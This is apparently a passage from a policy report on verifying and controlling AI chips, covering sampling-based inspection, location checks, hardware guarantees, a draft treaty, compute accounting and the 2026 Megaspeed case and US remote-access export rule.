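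The scheme covers the training of models, not their theft. Shavit says that once a model is trained, others could copy its weights undetectably and run them on consumer graphics cards. But in a footnote he suggests that chips could also save weights while a model answers questions. Anyone who ran a stolen model on such chips would have to explain weights for which they had no transcript.

### How many chips to check

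Suppose owners have secretly sold 1% of the chips on a register. An inspector who checks one entry at random has a 99% chance of finding the chip in place. The chance of finding every chip in place in *s* random checks is 0.99<sup>*s*</sup>, which first falls below 5% at 299 checks. So 299 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip.

The answer is about 299 whether the register lists 100,000 chips or 10 million, which makes sampling look very cheap. But 1% of 10 million is 100,000 chips. If inspectors care about a fixed number of missing chips, as nuclear inspectors care about 8 kg of plutonium, the work grows with the register:

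| Chips on the register | Chips missing | Share missing | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 1% | 299 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| 10 million | 1,000 | 0.01% | about 30,000 |
| 10 million | 8 | 0.00008% | about 3.1 million |

If one eight-chip server went missing from a register of 10 million chips, inspectors would have to visit almost a third of the chips to be confident of noticing.

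All these figures depend on the register being complete. Inspectors choose which chips to check from the register, so they will miss any unregistered chip, however many they check. To detect unregistered chips, they would have to compare the register with the factories' output.

Shavit's own calculation concerns something harder to find than a missing chip, namely a chip that took part in an illegal training run and saved some of its weights. Take an owner with 100,000 H100s who secretly does a run of about 10²⁵ operations:

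1. The run takes about 115,000 chip-days. To finish in 30 days, the owner needs about 3,800 chips, or 3.8% of the stock.
2. If each chip saves its weights once every ten days on average, the chance that it does so at least once in 30 days is 1 − e⁻³, or 95%.
3. A randomly chosen chip therefore has about a 3.6% chance of holding evidence.
4. The chance that every check misses falls below 10% at 63 checks.

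With 63 checks a month, inspectors would make about 770 a year, in line with the 771 in Shavit's table. The owner gains little by training more slowly on fewer chips, because inspectors then have more months to find one of them. However, weights saved before the run passes the legal limit are not evidence of a violation, so Shavit guarantees detection only for runs of at least twice the limit.

He also estimates that inspectors worldwide would need to make about 232,000 checks a year to catch runs of 10²⁵ operations, assuming 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021. Smaller runs are much harder to catch. Catching one the size of GPT-3's, about 3 × 10²³ operations, would take 2.4 million checks a year among 10 million H100s.

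### Checking where a chip is

Since 2023, the most progress has been on checking which country a chip is in, which is easier than checking what it has been doing. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains how a location check uses the signing key that modern AI chips already contain. If a chip is supposed to be in Malaysia, a trusted server nearby, called a landmark, sends it a message. The chip signs a reply, and the server times the round trip.

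Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so the chip can be at most 100 km from the landmark for each millisecond of the round trip. If a landmark in Singapore gets a reply within 8 milliseconds, the chip is within 800 km. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, could not reply in under 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't speed it up to make the chip seem nearer.

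*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes combining several landmarks to narrow down a chip's position, but considers network measurements insufficient on their own. Satellites could help, though chip owners would probably have to install antennas. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates that a software-only scheme would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer reports a successful demonstration on Nvidia's H100s. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that chipmakers could send out a firmware update to make checks automatic.

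A chip packed in a crate can't respond to a landmark, however. According to IAPS's summary of that paper, the method reveals little while chips are in shipping or storage, which is when smugglers often divert them. The summary suggests using the timing check first, then sending inspectors or asking for a video tour when something looks wrong.

The Chip Security Act, a US bill introduced in May 2025, would require location checks on exported AI chips. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, objected that the requirements were untested and might not be feasible. But Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia representatives had told him privately that the company could track its chips, though they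 never put this in writing. Nvidia did not comment. Its Fleet Intelligence tool, introduced in December 2025 to let customers monitor their chips, can identify the country a chip is in.

In early December 2026, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence package, which Congress still had to pass. The bill would only provide for locating chips. According to CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page supporting the bill, its text says it must not be read as requiring a kill switch. Foster plans a stricter bill next year that would require advanced chips to verify their licences before connecting.

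In Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, the technology industry group ITI objects to the bill's mention of "workload verification methods". It fears that a duty to report to the US government on what customers run would drive foreign buyers away. Counting chips requires knowing only where they are, but Shavit's inspectors would also need to know what the chips had run.

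### Chips that enforce rules

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes building much of the inspection into the hardware. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which would handle all its input and output. The guarantee processor could report how much computing the AI chip has done, block large jobs that lack a current licence, or stop the chip unless it is verifiably near a trusted landmark. It could also block the chip unless the owner installed a firmware update about every three months. If somebody forced the enclosure open, the device would wipe its secret keys and could permanently disable the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

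This design would do more about stolen weights than Shavit's scheme, because the guarantee processor could encrypt weights before they leave the device, as in confidential computing. Only specified devices of the same kind could then read them.

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider changes to new chips, retrofits for existing ones, and changes to firmware and ordinary software. They are confident that some version of these guarantees is feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security or on the rules they can enforce.

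Inspectors could impose a cruder limit without new chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes grouping chips into small pods whose links to the outside are too slow for the pods to train a model together. Kulp and colleagues at RAND discussed this in 2024 for newly made chips, but operators could also do it with networking equipment, and inspectors could confirm it with cameras and visits. Slow links would hamper a large training run but not a thief running a stolen model, because a pod that can hold the model needs to send out only its answers.

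### A draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would make the register of chips a legal requirement. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US group that wants to halt progress towards superhuman AI. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴.

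Its rules for chips resemble nuclear accounting more closely than anything proposed for weights. Any linked group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. Within 120 days, each state would submit a register of these chips with their location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers, and would update it at least every 90 days. States would give 14 days' notice before moving chips and wait for approval. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors certified their destruction, so nobody could write off a working chip as scrap the way Smirnov hid uranium among the Luch plant's losses. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory until they were installed in a declared facility.

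Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide, and that intelligence agencies could probably locate one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and they expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. They chose a threshold of 16 partly because a lower one looked even less feasible to enforce.

Sixteen H100s can run the 1.05-trillion-parameter model described earlier for dozens of people at once, so a group could run a stolen copy without having to declare its chips. The treaty is meant to prevent the training of dangerous models, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that controlling the use of finished ones would take more invasive measures. They also acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not exist.

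Much of what these schemes rely on is still on paper:

| Component | State of development |
|---|---|
| Chips that prove their identity with a built-in key | On the market |
| Timing checks of a chip's location | Demonstrated on H100s, but not yet a legal requirement in the US in early December 2026 |
| A worldwide register of chips | Proposals and a draft treaty |
| Firmware that saves weights for inspectors | Shavit's design |
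| Proof that a training transcript is genuine | Open research problem |
| Guarantee processors | Design from 2025 |

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that on-chip controls secure enough to rely on against a capable state were two to five years away. They knew of no significant progress since a 2024 study that gave the same range.

### What a count of chips would miss

The proposals are weakest against somebody who only wants to run a stolen model, because that takes few chips. By Shavit's figures, a training run of about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations would occupy 4,000 H100s for a year, roughly 500 times as many chips as one server holds. A register can expose a secret training run of that size, but it can't reliably detect someone running a stolen model on a few chips.

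Training also becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years, which 16 H100s could finish in three days. Progress can also come in jumps, and they cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed about sevenfold.

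Shavit replies that the training runs of greatest concern are probably those near the frontier, which will still need many chips. Scher and colleagues want to restrict research into better training methods, a drastic measure that counting chips could not verify. Controls on training would do little to stop a thief who already has the weights from using them.

A cheat could also spread the work over many sites, but this is hard because the chips constantly exchange large amounts of data during training. Shavit compares a data-centre chip, which can exchange 900 gigabytes a second, with a gaming card, which can exchange 64. Researchers have trained models over slow links, but this was much slower and more expensive. If several owners each lent a few registered chips to a joint run, inspectors could treat them as one owner and check more chips.

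Copies of a finished model have much less need to exchange data. A thief could run a thousand agents on 250 eight-chip servers, each in a different building, and every site would be below the treaty's threshold. The treaty forbids splitting up chips to evade monitoring, but inspectors would have to find the sites to enforce the ban.

Chips already sold are another gap. In 2023 Shavit wrote that buyers already had hundreds of thousands, many without the security features that his scheme needs, and that governments might not be able to locate them. He expected them to matter less as newer chips outpaced them. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. They would look for old chips through sales records, power use, whistleblowers and interviews with data-centre technicians. Scher and colleagues have the better argument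 for stolen weights, because an old chip with enough memory can hold a stolen model however fast newer chips become.

The owner of an old chip could also refuse a firmware update that makes the chip report its location. If the register is complete, the missing reports would themselves be a reason to inspect the chip, although idle and stored chips do not report either.

Finally, the small number of factories may grow. Horowitz and Kahn expect Chinese companies to catch up in time, and argue that export controls give them a reason to. They think such controls delay the spread of a technology rather than stop it. The treaty would address this by monitoring factories everywhere, which requires China to take part. If China stayed out, the register would cover only chips made in other countries.

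### An insider who already has the chips

A working chip register would restrict what an employee could do after leaving with a copy of the weights on a drive. He could still run the model on a rented server, but he could not run thousands of copies for long without using registered chips. His copy would also be less valuable to a buyer whose chips inspectors can examine, though not to a state with a secret stock of chips.

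An executive who directs the developer's clusters could misuse its model without stealing a copy or smuggling chips. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which a small group uses highly advanced AI to carry out a coup that would once have needed many human conspirators. Such a group could run the company's own model on the company's own chips, all of them registered, licensed and in the right country. Only a record of what the chips were doing could expose the misuse, and somebody outside the group would have to keep it.

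Such records have been proposed, though for other purposes. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that companies track how much computing goes to training, experiments, evaluation, internal use of their models and outside customers. The aim is to detect AI systems taking over the work of AI research, which might show up as a growing share of computing for internal use. The paper considers this fairly feasible, because companies probably already track their compute closely to control costs. The difficulty is deciding which category a job belongs to.

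*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that data-centre operators keep a register of the jobs they run, and that a mutually trusted data centre re-run some of them to confirm that they took place. A RAND study, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), calls the broader idea compute accounting. An inspector estimates the total computing the chips did and how much of it the declared jobs account for. If they account for nearly all of it, little is left over for a large secret job.

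This is again a material balance, with chip-hours in place of kilograms. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, which provide 72 million chip-hours in 30 days. If an inspector can measure use only to within 2%, the error is 1.44 million chip-hours, the same as 2,000 chips running all month. On the assumptions used earlier, somebody could run a thousand copies of a large model as agents and hide them within that error. One server running all month uses 0.008% of the total and would be far harder to find.

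The inspector can't rely on the developer's software for the total, because an insider may control that software. The RAND study therefore considers sensors outside the chips. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) examines one kind, a meter on the power feed. Every operation uses energy, so a cluster's power draw limits how much computing it can have done, and the paper derives an upper bound on the hidden computing. The meter measures the amount of computing but not its purpose.

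*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes fingerprinting all the data that enters or leaves a cluster. Inspectors could then check a developer's account of its work against the fingerprints. The method does not address undeclared chips, but an executive who misuses the company's own cluster would be using declared ones.

He could still misdescribe the work. If his staff classify the jobs, he can have them enter a private project as "experiments", and the balance will show nothing unexplained. An outside auditor could pick chip-hours at random and demand evidence of what each chip was doing. If 2% of chip-hours went to the private project, 149 such checks would have a 95% chance of including at least one of its chip-hours. The auditor should sample chip-hours rather than jobs, because a huge project may be one line among thousands in the job list.

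An auditor who finds the right hour still has to recognise the misuse. Re-running a job can show that the model produced certain answers to certain questions, but not why somebody wanted them. The auditor would probably have to read the questions, which the company may regard as its most sensitive research. AI Frontiers has also published an argument for giving auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies, as part of a US–Chinese slowdown deal that would not have to wait for new technology.

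Guarantee processors could limit the executive's power in advance by refusing certain large jobs unless several parties approve. Petrie and colleagues leave open who would set the rules, with options ranging from the chip's owner alone to a group of states. If the owner sets them, an executive who controls the company can change them, much as the administrator of a key service can add himself to its list.

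*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) asks developers to report on their defences against employees who might misuse, steal or alter internal models. It notes that even leading developers admit they can't yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a foreign intelligence service. Most of the detail would go to regulators in confidence, because publishing it would help the people the defences are meant to stop.

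## Chip custody in practice: Megaspeed and the US rule of November 2026

The worldwide chip register exists only in proposals. For now, the United States tries to keep advanced chips from Chinese companies with export licences, sellers' records and occasional site visits. The criminal investigation of Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, shows how well those methods worked on one very large customer.

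### What investigators have said about Megaspeed

The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* reports that Megaspeed provides computing power to Chinese companies from Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres, some of them in Malaysia. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and adds that some of the chips may have gone to China. Assuming each chip costs $40,000, including its share of the server, $12 billion buys about 300,000 chips. This is a rough estimate of everything Megaspeed may have ordered, and it doesn't show how many chips were diverted.

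The US Commerce and Justice departments described the Megaspeed case in a joint statement on 16 November 2026. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and in May 2025 asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and Commerce agents and Singapore law enforcement checked Megaspeed on site. The Justice Department then took the lead in the criminal investigation.

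Singapore's government has confirmed that it investigated "potential false declarations" about servers that passed through Singapore to Malaysia and may have gone on to another destination. Malaysia says it is investigating whether chips that entered the country later left it.

This shows that three governments had suspicions, but not that anyone smuggled chips. The joint statement refers to criminal conduct that "may have occurred". According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), the Justice Department's statement did not allege wrongdoing by Nvidia or Commerce officials.

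The investigation was slow by the standards of nuclear custody. At least five months passed between its opening and Nvidia's decision to stop selling, while the IAEA aims to detect a loss of weapons-ready plutonium within a month. The "no sell" list also stops only new purchases, so it doesn't affect chips that Megaspeed already had.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that Commerce was late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. Democrats on two House committees asked Lutnick for records, due by 1 December, showing whether Nvidia had contacted investigators and whether anyone had halted the inquiry. These claims remain unproven. If Bessent is right, a better count of chips would not have been enough, because officials who already had grounds for suspicion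 were slow to act.

### Chips that move and chips that stay

If somebody shipped Megaspeed's servers from Malaysia to China, those servers are missing from the racks in Malaysia. An inspector with Nvidia's delivery records could pick serial numbers at random and look for the matching chips. If a tenth of 300,000 chips had left, 29 checks would give a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If 1% had left, it would take the 299 checks worked out earlier, which would still cost little next to a $12 billion order.

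However, the inspector has to visit the right building. EconoTimes reports that the June 2025 check took place in Singapore. Megaspeed was also using data centres in Malaysia, and a visit to Singapore could not have shown whether the racks there were full.

Renting chips leaves no gap in a physical count. An engineer in Shenzhen can log in to a server in Malaysia, upload a model, send it questions and read the answers. The chips stay in their racks with the right serial numbers, and a location check correctly places them in Malaysia.

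| Check | If the servers went to China | If a Chinese company rents them where they are |
|---|---|---|
| Counting serial numbers on site | Empty slots | Nothing unusual |
| Timing the chips' replies to a nearby server | No reply, or one that is too slow | Nothing unusual |
| Comparing power use with the declared number of chips | Too little power | Nothing unusual |
| Reading the data centre's customer records | Probably nothing | The customer's name, if the records are honest |

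Malaysia is moving towards the power check in the table. Its trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their imports of AI chips and their power use, The Vanguard USA (2026) reported. A busy H100 and its share of the server draw roughly 1.3 kilowatts, so 10,000 of them should draw about 13 megawatts. A site that declared 10,000 chips and drew 3 megawatts month after month would have either idle chips or missing ones, and an inspector could find out which. The same figures would not reveal a foreign tenant, because its work uses as much power as anyone else's.

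For several years renting chips also looked legal. In October 2023 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security barred sales of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the wording did not expressly cover selling such a company time on the chips. The bureau had separately advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing power, because the provider ships nothing to the user. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of advanced American chips.

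This makes smuggling hard to measure. Import figures show chips arriving in Malaysia, but not whether they were smuggled onwards, rented to a Chinese company or used locally. Commentators in the National Law Review suspect that some were diverted, but note that a Chinese company had less reason to smuggle chips while it could apparently rent them lawfully. If they are right, an estimate that treated every surplus chip in Southeast Asia as smuggled would be far too high, and restricting rental may make smuggling more attractive.

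Finding an Nvidia chip in China doesn't prove that it arrived illegally either, because some sales there are lawful. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) stopped presuming it would refuse licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200 and began considering applications case by case from applicants that meet certain conditions. An inspector who found an H200 in a Shanghai data centre would need its serial number and the licence records to know whether it had arrived legally.

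### What the November rule requires

The United States moved to restrict chip rental with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule announced in mid-November and in force from 19 November. Its stated purpose is to stop companies in "countries of concern" from using American chips to train advanced models. The rule uses "super intelligence" (SI) in place of "artificial intelligence", in line with an executive order.

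Anyone who sends advanced chips to a foreign data centre now needs a licence if they know that the data centre will give restricted companies access to "a significant volume of computing power". A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. The embargo list has 22 countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

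The rule sets the threshold for "significant" at 12 million in total processing performance (TPP), the measure the bureau uses to rate each type of chip. Anything above that requires a licence. The Vanguard USA, relaying TechCrunch, puts the threshold at about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. The count covers all the restricted companies that use a data centre, and treats several data centres as one if they share their work "as a unified whole", as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains.

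For a chip seller and a data centre in, say, Malaysia, the rule works roughly like this:

1. The seller asks the data centre who its customers are and who owns them, directly or indirectly, and keeps the answers.
2. If the data centre can't or won't answer, the bureau presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use. The seller has to resolve the doubt before shipping.
3. If the data centre later starts renting more than the threshold to restricted companies, the bureau counts the change of use as a new transfer, although no chip has moved. Whoever holds the chips then needs a licence, even if somebody else imported them.
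4. A data centre that was already doing this before the rule came out has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if it wants to continue.

The questions have to go beyond the data centre's direct customers, because the rule also covers customers who train or provide models for restricted companies, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Suppliers may therefore need to learn about their customers' customers, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not entitle them to that information.

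Separately, anyone sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now needs a licence whatever the chips are for, because the bureau sees a higher risk of diversion there. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for some preapproved companies.

The rule has two main exemptions:

- Recipients in the five countries that have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's, in the United States need no destination licence, provided that the supplier reports each month. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists what goes into the reports, including the product, the quantity, the TPP, the destination, the date and the companies involved. American operators still need a licence to rent more than the threshold to restricted companies.
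- Data centres may exceed the threshold for systems that only rank or suggest products and content, such as an online shop's recommendations, if somebody reports the arrangement to the bureau. A system that generates new content does not qualify.

The monthly reports come closest to the opening stock in a material balance. The bureau would learn from them, for example, that 800 chips of a certain type went to a certain company in Johor in March. But National Law Review's list does not include serial numbers, so an inspector could not tell from a report alone whether the 800 chips in the racks were the same ones. Another limitation is that the reports cover American companies, while the suspicions in the Megaspeed case concern a Singaporean one.

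The rule's main weakness is that it depends on what data centres report about their customers. A Chinese company can rent through a firm registered in Singapore whose owners are hard to trace, and a data centre that wants the business has little reason to investigate. The Luch plant relied on Smirnov's own figures for how much uranium it had lost, and the bureau similarly relies on operators to report uses that would lose them a customer. The presumption of knowledge is a reasonable response when information is withheld, but it does less when someone gives a plausible false answer.

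### Objections to the rule

WilmerHale questions whether the bureau has the legal power to control remote access. The bureau had earlier advised that renting out computing power was not an export, and it had supported a bill to extend its authority, which suggests it thought it needed the bill. The firm also considers the threshold low, because the Biden administration's abandoned framework let companies export more than twice that much computing power as a small order without a licence.

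Even more contentiously, the bureau now maintains that its 2023 wording already covered some rentals. According to WilmerHale, the bureau thinks sellers already needed a licence if, for instance, a restricted company was renting more than half of a data centre's computing power, and that anyone who broke that requirement should report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the bureau's claims about earlier arrangements "significant but contestable". If a court agreed with the critics, companies that rented in good faith would escape penalties, and Chinese companies could go back to renting until Congress changed the law.

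Beijing has called the controls "economic coercion". At a White House briefing on 20 November, Trump seemed to want to go much further than the controls, saying that the United States would not allow data centres "to go into other countries because China will take all of them". He gave no details and said that he had not briefed his officials.

The rule also leaves out data centres in the United States. It covers chips sent to a foreign country or moved within one, so a Chinese company that rents from a data centre in Virginia appears to fall outside it. On 12 November a group of senators had urged Commerce to address the American subsidiaries of Chinese companies, as well as smuggling and remote access.

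### Eight chips and 750

The threshold is far above the computing power a thief needs to run a stolen model. At about 16,000 TPP per H100, the eight-chip server that can hold a compressed model of 1.05 trillion parameters has 128,000 TPP, roughly 1% of the limit. The table is still based on four agents per server.

| H100 chips | TPP | Share of the threshold | Agents running a stolen model |
|---|---|---|---|
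| 8, one server | 128,000 | 1% | 4 |
| 16, the limit in the draft treaty | 256,000 | 2% | 8 |
| 750, the rule's threshold | 12 million | 100% | about 370 |
| 2,000 | 32 million | 267% | 1,000 |

At $3 an hour per chip, a restricted company could spend nearly $20 million a year at one data centre without anyone needing a licence. That would rent 750 H100s, which could complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for the most advanced models, in about five months.

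TPP is also a poor measure of the capacity to run a stolen model. It reflects how fast a chip calculates, but whether the weights fit depends on memory. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100 but 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, so 750 H200s can hold about three-quarters more copies of a model than 750 H100s.

Splitting the work between sites would get around the limit, as it would under the draft treaty. The rule adds sites together only if they are linked, so the 2,000 H100s for a thousand agents could be split among three unconnected data centres, each with fewer than 750 chips in use. If the bureau discovers such an arrangement, it has some way to respond, because it can notify individual companies that they need a licence.

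A lower threshold would still not cover insiders. If an engineer left an American developer with a copy of its weights and rented a server in Germany, he would not be a restricted company, and the data centre would not need a licence from the bureau however many chips he used. His buyer might be a restricted company, but a state's intelligence service could rent through a front company. To catch a single stolen copy by monitoring rentals, data centres everywhere would have to check every customer who wanted as few as eight chips. Even then, they would learn only that someone was running a model.

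The rule was written for Chinese companies that want to train leading models, and the threshold makes more sense for them. Against weight theft, the rule is mainly useful when the thief wants to run the model at large scale. A rival company with stolen weights that wanted to serve millions of customers from rented American chips would need something like the 174,000 chips worked out earlier, and could hardly spread them over more than 200 unconnected data centres without attracting attention.

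### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia announced new safeguards of its own on 30 November. The company will require some overseas cloud providers that specialise in AI computing to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. The tool verifies which chips a provider has and where they are, so that the Commerce Department can audit them. Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery to make sure the chips are still where they should be.

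The tool solves the easier half of the problem, which is detecting chips that have been moved. If a provider unplugs 1,000 chips and ships them away, they stop reporting, and Nvidia has a reason to visit. If they later report from another country, the tool should show that too. But it won't show who is renting chips that stay where they are. To find that out, Nvidia depends on the same customer checks as everyone else.

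Fleet Intelligence still covers only a small share of AI chips. Nvidia put its coverage at more than 100,000 chips, about a third of what Megaspeed alone might have bought with $12 billion. That would be about 1% of the world's AI chips if there were 10 million, the figure used in the sampling examples. The announcement also applies only to "some" providers, and a company that intends to divert chips would prefer not to be among them.

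Nvidia also earns its money from the customers it is checking, so the Commerce Department would need to compare the tool's reports with Nvidia's full list of deliveries. Otherwise, a customer that never installed the tool would be missing from the reports, and nothing would look wrong. The Megaspeed case is a reason for this second check, because Nvidia stopped selling to the company only in the month after Commerce asked for its records.

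### The bills in Congress

The remote-access bill that the bureau supported, the Remote Access Security Act, would extend export controls to chips that foreign companies use through the cloud. Michael Lawler, the Republican congressman from New York who introduced it, told Congress that the existing controls on physical exports did not apply to remote access. His statement is hard to reconcile with the bureau's present view of its 2023 wording. The House has passed the bill, but it had not become law by mid-November. Nvidia now supports legislation that would give the November rule explicit authority.

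The Chip Security Act, the chip-tracking bill, was still pending in early December because Congress had not yet passed the annual defence package. Nvidia now requires some of its customers to prove where their chips are, which weakens the chip industry's objection that location checks are untested. However, a tool that works for willing cloud providers may still fail against a smuggler.

Other Senate proposals would let Congress review licences for selling advanced chips to China, or would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers. Bills that have not passed both chambers lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 and would have to be reintroduced.
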